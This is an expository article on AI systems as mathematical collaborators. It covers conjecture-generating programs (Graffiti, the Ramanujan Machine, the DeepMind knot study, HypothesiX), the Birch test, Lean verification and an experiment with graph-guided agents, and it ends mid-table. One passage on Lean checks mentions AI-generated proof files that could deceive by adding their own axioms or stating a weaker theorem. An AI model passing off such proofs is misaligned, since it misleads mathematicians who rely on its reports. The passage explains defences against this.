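# AI Systems as Mathematical Collaborators: Proposing Conjectures and Proof Ideas, and How to Assess Them

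## What mathematical collaborators do and what can be checked

An AI system acts as a mathematical collaborator when it contributes to research alongside people. It may propose a conjecture, a precise statement put forward as true but not yet proved. It may suggest a proof idea, meaning the strategy, construction or key intermediate result that makes a proof possible. It may also find a gap in an argument, or explain a proof to someone who does not follow it.

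Most of these systems run on a language model, an AI system trained first to predict text and then to reason at length and use tools. A language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching papers and running code, is an agent. A harness is software around one or more models that splits a task into steps, calls the models repeatedly and checks their work. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues built one such harness at Google DeepMind, the AI co-mathematician (*AI co-mathematician*, 2026), in which a coordinating agent discusses the project with the user and gives parts of it to other agents. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and formalization means writing a statement or a proof in such a language.

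By December 2026, AI systems had proved famous theorems. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) ranks two of them among the important open questions of their fields. In November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, and specialists certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". The main open questions now are whether AI systems can propose conjectures that mathematicians want to pursue, whether working with one leads a person to better research, and how to measure either. Efforts to measure the quality of conjectures had barely begun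 by the summer. In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, who have experts grade AI proofs, wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they had no concrete proposals for an experiment on new conjectures, definitions or frameworks.

### The research cycle on a small scale

Mathematical research usually involves choosing a question, forming definitions, testing examples, stating a conjecture, finding a proof idea, writing the proof, checking it and explaining it. Mathematicians rarely go through these steps once and in order. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how they work through intuition, false starts and partial computations before reaching a polished proof.

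Timothy Gowers gives a childhood example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). When he was about 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for k ≥ 3 no kth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others. He started with cubes, then simplified further by asking whether two successive cubes can differ by a cube. In symbols, the question is whether d(n) = (n+1)³ − n³ is a cube for any positive whole number n. The first values of d(n) are 7, 19, 37 and 61.

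Gowers took differences of these differences, found that they rise in equal steps, and went on to a general rule about nth powers. Another child might have noticed that 7, 19, 37 and 61 are all prime, and conjectured that d(n) is always prime. The next value, d(5) = 216 − 125 = 91 = 7 × 13, refutes this. But 91 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6, as do the earlier values and the next two, 127 and 169. The corrected conjecture is that d(n) always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6.

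The proof idea is to rewrite the formula. Multiplying out gives d(n) = 3n² + 3n + 1 = 3n(n+1) + 1. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so n(n+1) = 2k for some whole number k, and d(n) = 6k + 1. Anyone who can multiply out a cube can check the whole proof.

A picture shows where the 6 comes from. One dot sits in the middle, surrounded by hexagonal rings of 6 dots, then 12, then 18, and so on. After n rings there are 1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + n) dots, which is again 3n(n+1) + 1. The remainder is the dot in the middle, and the 6 is the number of sides of the hexagon.

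The result helps a little with the original question. A whole number and its cube leave the same remainder when divided by 6, so if d(n) were a cube, it would have to be the cube of 7, 13, 19 or some other number one more than a multiple of 6. The result does not rule out those cubes, so the cycle starts again with the narrower question of whether d(n) can be one of them.

### What the work is for

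The topologist William Thurston gave the best-known account of why proof is only part of mathematical work. *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994) asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Thurston preferred this to asking how they prove theorems, which assumes that progress consists of theorems. On the popular picture, he wrote, mathematicians begin with definitions, face a supply of important questions, and look for deductions that settle them. He objected that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. For example, the definition of a cube doesn't suggest dividing by 6.

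Thurston's evidence included the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computation. He thought the controversy that followed came from a wish for a proof people could understand, and had little to do with doubt that the theorem was true. He also drew on his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few could understand. Within a couple of years people were advising students to stay out of the field, although by his account many approachable questions remained. He had supposed that people wanted answers, but concluded that they cared more about understanding the mathematics themselves.

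This is one man's recollection, and he had his own work to defend. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited that work as a grand insight with an insufficient proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his experience to the needs of others.

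AI has revived the dispute. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, who hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Gowers did not sign. He sees a spectrum from people who solve problems in order to understand to people who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to call either temperament wrong. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that problem solving and understanding are hard to separate in practice because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. On any of these views, a count of theorems proved leaves out understanding, which mathematicians need as an end or as a means.

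### Four roles and how to confirm success in each

The steps of the cycle fall into four roles: proposing questions, proposing proof ideas, checking, and explaining. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences states that human expertise will remain essential for nearly the same list of roles. How far AI systems can share in these roles is an empirical question, and each role requires a different kind of evidence.

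| Role | What counts as success | What a computer can confirm | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | A new statement worth pursuing, which turns out true or fails instructively | Counterexamples; a formal proof or disproof, once someone has one | Whether it is new and whether it matters |
| Proposing proof ideas | The idea makes a proof possible | That the finished formal proof is valid | Whether an unfinished idea is promising; whether the proof depended on it |
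| Checking | Correct proofs pass and errors come to light | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Explaining | A reader can use and adapt the argument | Very little | Whether people understand |

**Proposing questions.** A single multiplication disproved the claim that d(n) is always prime. Novelty is harder to check, since a search can turn up an earlier statement of a conjecture but an empty search proves little. Worth is harder still. "d(n) always leaves remainder 1 on division by 3" is true and easy to prove, but it adds nothing to the result for 6. Moradifam expects judgements of what is interesting or deep to stay with people, because they rest on taste, experience and the culture of the field. Even experts can be slow to make them. Thurston recalled that when he proposed his geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional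 spaces, topologists took a while just to understand what it meant and why it was relevant. A panel that scored it in the first month might well have given it a low score.

**Proposing proof ideas.** The natural way to confirm a proof idea is to finish a proof that uses it. Experts' earlier opinions are also informative. Thurston noted that specialists came to believe Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details contained a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor needed another year to repair, so the experts were right about the approach but could not have vouched for the proof. A proof checker can verify the details, but it does not identify which line, if any, contains the idea. If a computer proves the result about d(n) by trying each of the six possible remainders of n, the checker will accept that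 proof as readily as the one that uses the fact that n(n+1) is even.

**Checking.** *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Formalization used to be very slow. For example, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own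 papers.

The kernel establishes that a given formal statement follows from given definitions and axioms. A proof file can still be misleading, for instance if it adds its own axiom, so Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The user can list every axiom the proof relies on, run the stored proof through the kernel again, and finally use a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation and tests whether it proves exactly that statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, for which it recommends the stronger checks. Even after all these checks, the user must still assume, among other things, that a person wrote the intended statement correctly.

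That assumption can fail in a single line. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass, so the error would come to light. But if an error left the statement true but weaker than intended, the kernel would accept the proof and the error would not be exposed. A similar problem is common in practice. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the crucial definitions alone take about 5,600 lines of AI-generated Lean, and Buzzard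 had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

A failed check can be as useful as a successful one. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics as an outsider, describes submitting a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the proof but declined to look for the mistake and suggested using Lean. To formalize the last step, Fukui had to write down a claim that the manuscript had skipped, and he saw that he had no proof of it. He concludes that the judgement referees used to exercise is now needed in choosing the formal statement before the proof and in the work of understanding after it. Lean's kernel also doesn't check novelty or importance, so Lean will accept the theorem about d(n) however many people have already proved it.

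**Explaining.** *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine that produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would then have known that the theorem holds, but they would still have had to find the ideas that made the real proof important. An explanation should therefore be judged by what readers can do afterwards, such as adapting the argument to a related problem. Readers' own reports that they understood are weaker evidence. Moradifam, writing about students, warns that people mistake an AI system's fluent explanation for their own understanding.

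An AI system that is strong in one role may not speed up the rest of a mathematician's work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) guesses that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what would take him hours, because it is still poor at other parts of the work. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests why proof benchmarks are a weak guide to how much AI helps a mathematician.

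### Collaborator, tool or autonomous prover

A collaborator contributes ideas, responds to its partner's ideas, and changes what the partner does next. These three traits distinguish it from a tool and from a system that proves theorems alone.

Influencing a partner's work is not enough to make something a collaborator. When a calculator factors 91 as 7 × 13, the result refutes the conjecture about primes and so changes what the user does next. But the calculator contributes no idea, and it would return the same factors whatever the user was trying to do.

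A literature search can have an even larger effect. The young Gowers did not know that Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and he would have learned this from a search. But the idea would have been Euler's, and an ordinary search engine matches words without following the searcher's reasoning. A language model blurs the boundary between search and collaboration when it reads a half-formed argument, finds a theorem in a distant field and works out how to apply it. The application is a contribution in itself, and it responds to something the partner proposed.

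A human co-author normally shows all three marks. One co-author might suggest dividing by 6, hear the objection that this leaves 7, 13 and 19 open, and come back with a different approach that the other then tries. But a co-author listed only for running one computation has done the work of a tool in that project.

An autonomous prover contributes ideas, sometimes excellent ones, without an exchange with the user. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that some difficult research problems, including ones she had tried without success, can now be solved with a single prompt. The prompt names the problem, perhaps suggests results to build on, and tells the model to keep trying, check its work and return a paper with a Lean certificate. The user's ideas come in at the start, if at all, and the result may well change what the user does afterwards, but the two don't respond to each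 other's ideas while the model works. The same model could act as a collaborator in a long conversation with the same person. The marks of collaboration are features of the exchange rather than the proof, so a finished proof is poor evidence of collaboration unless a record of the conversation comes with it.

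## Programs that search for conjectures, and the Birch test

Programs proposed conjectures decades before language models existed. A computer can list inequalities faster than anyone can read them, and most of those that pass testing are as empty as the remark that d(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. So the hard part of designing the early programs was deciding which conjectures to discard.

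### Graffiti

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote the program Graffiti in 1984, according to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023). A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. An invariant is a number, such as the number of vertices, that depends on the graph and not on how it is drawn. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs and invariants and tested inequalities of simple forms such as I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L.

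Far too many inequalities hold for every graph in a small collection. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) describes the Dalmatian heuristic, which Fajtlowicz introduced to filter them. The program keeps a new bound only if it holds for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, is tighter than every bound already kept.

A small example shows how the filter works, using a stock that starts with the first four graphs in the table. For each graph, let n be the number of vertices, δ the smallest number of edges meeting at any vertex, and α the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge.

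| Graph | n | δ | α | n/2 | n − 1 | n − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Square | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Four vertices, all joined | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Star with three arms (added later) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The bound α ≤ n/3 fails on the square. The bound α ≤ n/2, which *The Optimist* (2024) gives as an example of what Graffiti might propose, holds for all four graphs, so the program keeps it. The bound α ≤ n − 1 also holds for all four, but the program drops it because it is looser than n/2 on each. The program keeps α ≤ n − δ because it is tighter than n/2 on the triangle and on the four joined vertices.

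Adding the star to the stock refutes α ≤ n/2, because the star's three outer vertices are not joined to each other, so α = 3 while n/2 = 2. The filter had kept this false statement and discarded a true one, α ≤ n − 1, which holds for every graph that has an edge. The false statement survived because in each of the first four graphs every vertex has the same number of edges, and α ≤ n/2 is a theorem for graphs of that kind. The other survivor, α ≤ n − δ, is true of all graphs, since any vertex in the largest unjoined set has at least δ neighbours, all of them outside the set.

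A later program, TxGraffiti, uses a different filter, described in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024). The program keeps a conjecture only if the two sides are equal on some graph where no earlier conjecture in the list gives equality. If α ≤ n − δ came first, this rule would remove α ≤ n/2 even before anyone thought of the star, because n/2 is exact only for the square, and n − δ is exact there too.

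Graffiti's conjectures led to a good deal of work by other people, mostly in graph theory but also in mathematical chemistry. Few conjecturing programs since have had that effect.

### The Ramanujan Machine

For formulas about constants such as e and π, a program needs no stock of examples, because it can compute both sides to as many digits as it likes. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, built a search on this idea, and *Nature* published a version in 2021. One formula it found is

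e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Cutting the right-hand side off after one, two, three and four terms gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845. The left-hand side is 3.7844 to four decimal places.

The main algorithm computes many continued fractions like the one above, whose terms follow simple whole-number patterns, and stores their values to about ten digits in a lookup table. It then computes many simple expressions in the constant, such as e/(e − 2), and looks up each value in the table. With a million candidates on each side, this takes about two million steps instead of a trillion comparisons. Many ten-digit matches are coincidences, so the program rechecks them with more digits, in some cases up to 2,000.

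Raayoni and colleagues estimated that a search over a billion candidates has less than a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of producing an accidental match to more than 50 digits. But a numerical match doesn't explain why a formula holds, and the team accepted that no amount of accuracy replaces a proof. The formula for e was simple to prove. Mathematicians who read the preprint proved several others, but some formulas, including ones for π² and for a value of the Riemann zeta function, were still unproved in the 2020 version.

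### The DeepMind knot study

Both programs required a person to fix the form of the conjecture in advance. In 2021 a team from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and three university mathematicians tried to loosen this restriction. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) credited Graffiti with useful conjectures but thought its methods hard to extend to other fields. They called the Ramanujan Machine's method general but thought it had not yet produced anything mathematically valuable. They proposed training a neural network to predict one quantity from others, then studying the network for clues to a formula.

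Their best-known example concerns knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. One important invariant of a knot is its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. The space around most knots also has a natural geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives measurements such as volume. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, topologists at Oxford, chose the question. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator* (2022) reports that the early experiments produced many patterns the two already knew or knew to be false. They discarded these and settled on the signature.

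DeepMind's researchers assembled about 2.7 million knots and trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. On knots held back from training, it was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and never off by more than 2. So there was probably a relation, but the network did not produce a formula for it.

The next step was attribution, which measures how much a network's error changes when each input changes slightly. Three inputs stood out, all describing the cusp, a tube around the knot whose surface unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and is a real number. The other side, μ, runs around the tube and is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two inputs. A network trained on these three numbers alone did about as well as the first network.

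People then took over. The mathematicians combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Here Re means the real part, and the slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For a simple knot called the stevedore, λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, which gives a slope of about 1.83, and the signature is 0. For a more complicated knot, the slope is −18.61 and the signature −8. In each case the slope is within 3 of twice the signature. A straight-line fit using the slope alone matched the network's 78%. Juhász and Lackenby's first conjecture was that the gap is never large compared with the volume. For some constants c₁ and c₂, and every hyperbolic knot K,

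|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ(K) is the signature and vol(K) the volume.

This conjecture is false. In *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby recalls that the team verified it in millions of cases before disproving it. The counterexamples came from about 36,000 knots that the team built from repeated braids to break the conjecture. In *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why such knots exist. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction and are given q full twists, the slope changes by about −9q and twice the signature by about −8q, so the gap between them grows like q while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Like the four graphs in the toy stock, the millions of supporting cases did not include the kind of example that could disprove the conjecture being tested.

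Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in the space around the knot, and a measurement called the injectivity radius, inj(K), becomes small when there is one. Quanta Magazine attributes the decision to bring it in to Juhász and Lackenby's trained intuition. The *Nature* paper adds that it was one of the next most prominent inputs in the attribution results, so the network may have helped here too. The corrected statement is a theorem. For some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K,

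|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

Human mathematicians devised the proof. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, limits how complicated the surface can be, and applies an older theorem that recovers the signature from any such surface. Numerical experiments suggest that c = 0.3 may be enough.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) split the project into 11 steps and found machine learning in only two: reaching 78% accuracy and picking out the three inputs. He argued that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since there were so few inputs and the relation was simple. He did not rerun the analysis, and a straight-line fit to λ and μ would not have produced the slope, because the formula involves a division. Still, his account of who did what is right. Two experts used the network to find where to look in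 a field they knew well, and they did everything that required knowing what a knot is. The network was therefore closer to a tool than a collaborator, despite Quanta Magazine's headline.

Davis gave the network more credit in the *Nature* paper's second study, in representation theory, where the inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 vertices. The attribution results surprised the mathematicians, and the work produced a theorem and a new conjecture. If true, the conjecture would settle a problem that was then 40 years old.

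### The Birch test

In 2023 a group of mathematicians and physicists in Cambridge watched a recorded lecture by Bryan Birch, the number theorist who in the 1960s helped find the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture by plotting computer data. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that the group then proposed, half as a joke, a successor to the Turing test for mathematical discovery. He and Mikhail Burtsev published the Birch test in *Nature* early the next year. It sets three conditions:

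- **Automatic:** the AI system makes the discovery without human intervention.
- **Interpretable:** the discovery is concrete enough for someone to state it as a conjecture.
- **Non-trivial:** it is hard and interesting enough that mathematicians work on it.

The second condition rules out a network that only predicts well. Yang-Hui He applies it to his own first experiment, from 2017, which predicted numerical features of certain geometric spaces very accurately and suggested no theorem. The first condition has a loose reading and a strict one. On the strict reading, in *Mathematics* (2025), people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm. Applied to the three older systems, the test gives these results:

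| System | Automatic | Interpretable | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Only loosely: Fajtlowicz chose the graphs, the invariants and the forms | Yes | Yes: other mathematicians took up its conjectures |
| Ramanujan Machine | Only loosely: the search ran by itself, but people chose the constants and the type of formula | Yes | Doubtful: others did work on the formulas, but some had short proofs and their wider value is unclear |
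| Knot study | No: people chose the question, defined the slope and wrote both inequalities | Yes, but only after people had written the inequality | No, according to He: the team proved the result itself |

Graffiti does best on the Birch test, which is awkward for a test meant to set a high bar for modern AI. The strict form of the first condition is nearly impossible to meet, since somebody has to write or choose the algorithm. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would also fail it, because two people decided what to plot and saw the pattern.

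The verdict on the knot theorem shows a problem with the third condition. How long a conjecture stays open depends on who is trying to prove it as well as on how good it is. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) calls the relation novel, interesting and precise, but still fails it on the grounds that such results were either readily proved or not yet influential enough. By this standard, a conjecture does worse if whoever proposes it is good at proving things. Now that AI systems prove hard theorems, a system might propose an excellent conjecture and prove it the same day, and the conjecture would fail for the same reason.

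Yang-Hui He wrote in November 2026 that no major conjecture raised by AI had yet passed the Birch test. In his view, the closest was one he helped to find about elliptic curves, a family of equations central to number theory. Each curve has a whole number called its rank. He and three colleagues averaged certain coefficients over many curves of the same rank and found that the averages rise and fall in a pattern that looks like a flock of starlings, which is why it is called murmurations. The resulting conjecture is non-trivial, since number theorists are still working on it, but people steered the discovery throughout. He also notes that several solutions AI systems found in the summer of 2026 meet all three conditions in their way, but they answered questions that people had asked, and he regards creating new problems as the most important part of the test.

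### HypothesiX and distance as a measure of value

In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, Madhuparna Das (2026) set out in June to meet the Birch conditions with a language model. The system, HypothesiX, combines OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reasoning layer and 71 files from Mathlib, and produced 78 conjectures about the distribution of prime numbers. The paper also proposes a formula for scoring non-triviality, so that people don't have to judge every conjecture by hand.

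The paper doesn't report how many of the 78 were duplicates or already known. It mentions 792 generated conjectures, of which about 420 were unique, but these came from an earlier system, and Das misquotes the total. In *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs*, Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo (2024) had three models, versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, write conjectures about a little-studied construction in group theory. They got 757 outputs, of which 420 (55.5%) were unique. Someone who had written on the construction checked all 420 and found one known theorem, which was already in the prompt.

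However, conjectures could count as unique even if they differed only in a number. GPT-4, for example, produced separate conjectures about whether the size of the construction could reach 2, 3, 6, 8 and so on. Each model also wrote code to look for counterexamples to its conjectures. The code would not run for 271 of the 420 conjectures. Of the rest, 109 turned out to be false, and the code found no counterexamples to the other 40. Chuharski and colleagues did not think any of them profound.

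HypothesiX's showcase conjecture is more ambitious. Das asked for an inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, and specified only "something simple yet non-trivial". The system responded by defining a new function, B_Q(x). For a whole number Q, the primes up to x fall into groups according to their remainders on division by Q. If the smaller prime of a twin pair leaves remainder r, the larger leaves r + 2, so the number of such pairs can't exceed the size of the smaller of those two groups. B_Q(x) is the sum of these limits over the remainders r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. The conjecture is that the number of twin pairs up to x never exceeds B_Q(x) + 2, for any x ≥ 7 and any Q that is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor.

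For Q = 6 and x = 31, there are five primes with remainder 5 and four with remainder 1, so B is 4. There are five twin pairs, and the inequality holds comfortably. Das checked Q = 30 and Q = 210 for x up to a million and thought the conjecture was probably true in general.

The repaired inequality fails when Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310 and x = 13. Every prime up to 13 except 13 itself divides Q, so no remainder class that counts has a partner and B is 0. The inequality therefore allows at most 0 + 2 twin pairs up to 13, but there are three: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). Replacing the 2 with a larger constant does not help. If Q is the product of all the primes up to x, then B is 0 for every x, so the inequality would mean that there are only finitely many twin primes, the opposite of what number theorists expect. Das proves a weaker version, in which the constant may depend on Q.

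The scoring formula gave no warning of this. To build it, Das rated 18 well-known problems about primes from 1 to 10 on six features, such as how many results build on the problem and how many equivalent forms it has. The program compares the wording of a new conjecture with the 18 and estimates its features as a weighted average of theirs. It then calculates how far the new conjecture lies from the centre of the group:

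d² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)

Here θ is the list of six features, μ is now the average list for the 18 problems, and Σ describes how the features vary together. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to the variation within the group. A conjecture's score is the share of the 18 problems that are at least as close to μ as it is. The showcase conjecture has a d² of about 3.7, and three of the 18 problems are at least as close, so it scores 3/18, or 0.17. None of the 78 scores above 0.28.

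The scores for famous problems show that distance does not measure value. The Riemann hypothesis scores 1, but only because the scale is set that way. Legendre's conjecture, that there is a prime between any two consecutive squares, scores 0.94. Chowla's conjecture, which Das describes as widely regarded as deeper than the Riemann hypothesis, scores 0. Das replies that a score near 0 marks a conjecture at the centre of a deep subject, and that a conjecture far from everything known is either an important discovery or malformed. If scores are interpreted this way, no score could count against a conjecture.

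Das also acknowledges that a new conjecture's profile is always a blend of 18 existing problems, because its estimated features are an average of theirs. A conjecture unlike all of them would score too low, even though a test of originality most needs to identify such conjectures. The method may still be useful for a more modest purpose, such as helping a reviewer choose which known problem to compare with a new statement.

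A conjecture can be valuable even if it is close to older ones. Number theorists have spent years studying murmurations, which generalize Chebyshev's bias, a pattern in the primes known since the nineteenth century. How a conjecture compares with theorems that mathematicians already prize may be a better guide to its value than its distance from older conjectures.

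## Language-model agents that propose conjectures from research papers

HypothesiX worked from a prompt and a fixed set of library files. An agent can instead start from a research paper, read the work that came before and after it, and look for the next theorem in that line of research. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) tested a way of organizing that reading in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*. They observed that new theorems often alter old ones by dropping a hypothesis, strengthening a conclusion or moving a result to a new setting. They reasoned that an agent that writes these changes down should be better at proposing the next one.

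### The Theorem Evolution Graph

The agent keeps its notes as a Theorem Evolution Graph. Each node holds one theorem, stored as four items:

v = (σ, H, κ, s)

Here σ is the setting, such as finite groups, H is the list of hypotheses, κ is the conclusion and s is the source. An arrow from theorem u to theorem v means that v builds on u. Each arrow has two notes, which describe what changed between the theorems and the new idea that the change required. An ordinary citation graph shows only that one paper mentions another.

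The agent first identifies relevant theorems. It enters the main results of the seed paper in the graph, then follows the paper's references to earlier work and looks up later papers that cite it. It compares each new theorem with those already in the graph and draws the arrows between them. The software enforces this routine by preventing the agent from opening another paper until it has entered the last one in the graph or noted why it wasn't useful.

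The agent proposes conjectures while it reads. When a chain of arrows suggests a further step, the agent writes down a candidate conjecture, links it to the theorems that prompted it, and searches the literature for it. If someone has already proved the candidate, the agent adds it as a new node and looks for something beyond it. If someone has already posed it as an open problem, the agent drops it. At the end, the agent chooses one candidate to submit.

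### Two agents and a game

One of the seed papers concerns Wythoff Nim, a game for two players with two piles of tokens. On each turn a player takes any positive number of tokens from one pile, or the same number from both. Whoever takes the last token wins. A position is losing if the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 1 and 2 are a losing position, because every move leaves either a single pile or two equal piles, and the opponent can then take everything.

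Apart from two empty piles, the losing positions are the pairs (⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in either order. φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. Since φ² = φ + 1, the piles in the nth pair differ by n.

The seed paper, by Mirabel Hu, Daniel Sleator and William Tsin, asks what happens if someone overrules the game at finitely many positions and simply declares them winning or losing. Suppose that piles of 1 and 2, in either order, now count as winning for the player about to move. Working upwards from small piles gives these losing positions:

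| Difference between piles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1, 2 | 3, 5 | 4, 7 | 6, 10 | 8, 13 | 9, 15 | 11, 18 | 12, 20 |
| Altered game | 6, 7 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 4, 8 | 9, 14 | 10, 16 | 11, 18 | 12, 20 |

The first six pairs change and the next two do not. After that, up to a difference of 43, the only pairs that change are those with differences 9, 14, 23 and 37, and 10, 16, 26 and 42, each by one token per pile. These exceptions spread out quickly because each difference from 14 and 16 onwards is the sum of the two before it in its series, counting the 5 and 6 in the table. By the seed theorem, the losing positions settle back into the original pattern after any finite set of such changes, up to a whole-number shift (zero in this example).

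Both agents in the experiment proposed the same extension, to m-Wythoff Nim. When a player takes from both piles in this game, the two amounts must differ by less than m, so the ordinary game is the case m = 1. Both agents simulated altered versions of these games and found that no whole-number shift fitted the results.

The agent without a graph treated this failure as showing where the theorem stops applying. It wrote that "the defect structure is specific to Wythoff's Nim" and returned to the ordinary game. It then tested 406 alterations of that game, each relabelling a rectangle of positions, and conjectured a refinement of the seed theorem for them.

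The agent with a graph recorded the failed candidate and kept following references. Two citation steps from the seed paper it found a 2009 theorem by Urban Larsson about m-Wythoff Nim, in which the shift can be a fraction. Entering the two theorems in the same form showed what each one lacked:

| Statement | Game | Changes allowed | Resulting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed theorem | Ordinary Wythoff Nim | Any finite set | Original pattern with a whole-number shift |
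| Larsson's theorem | m-Wythoff Nim | One special family | Original pattern with a fractional shift |
| The agent's conjecture | Every m-Wythoff game | Any finite set | Original pattern with shifts given by a formula |

More exactly, the conjecture is that the pile sizes follow Beatty sequences, which have the form ⌊nα + γ⌋. The agent supplied a formula for the shift γ and allowed for exceptions whose number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of positions, as in the small example above. The agent could check its formula against Larsson's theorem, because a correct formula had to reproduce Larsson's shifts. The agent's formula did, and it also held for a random sample of other alterations.

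### How the conjectures compared

Kambhamettu and colleagues ran both kinds of agent on 30 seed papers. Eighteen came from a dataset and dealt mainly with discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. A collaborating mathematician chose the other 12 from their own work in algebra. Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had tools for finding papers and running code, and was limited to $7, one hour and 150 steps. The graph-building agent received detailed instructions, while the other was told to work however it judged best. The main experiment therefore compares one routine with no prescribed routine, and different detailed instructions might also have helped.

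Referee agents next looked for counterexamples, earlier sources, short proofs and reasons to call a conjecture routine, and a model from another company checked every serious objection. Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then acted as judges and chose between the two conjectures from each paper. A judge's choice can depend on which conjecture comes first, so each judge saw every pair in both orders, and an overall preference counted only if the judge chose the same conjecture both times.

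| What the judges compared | Graph preferred | No graph preferred | Graph's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50 | 29 | 63% |
| Significance | 103 | 54 | 66% |
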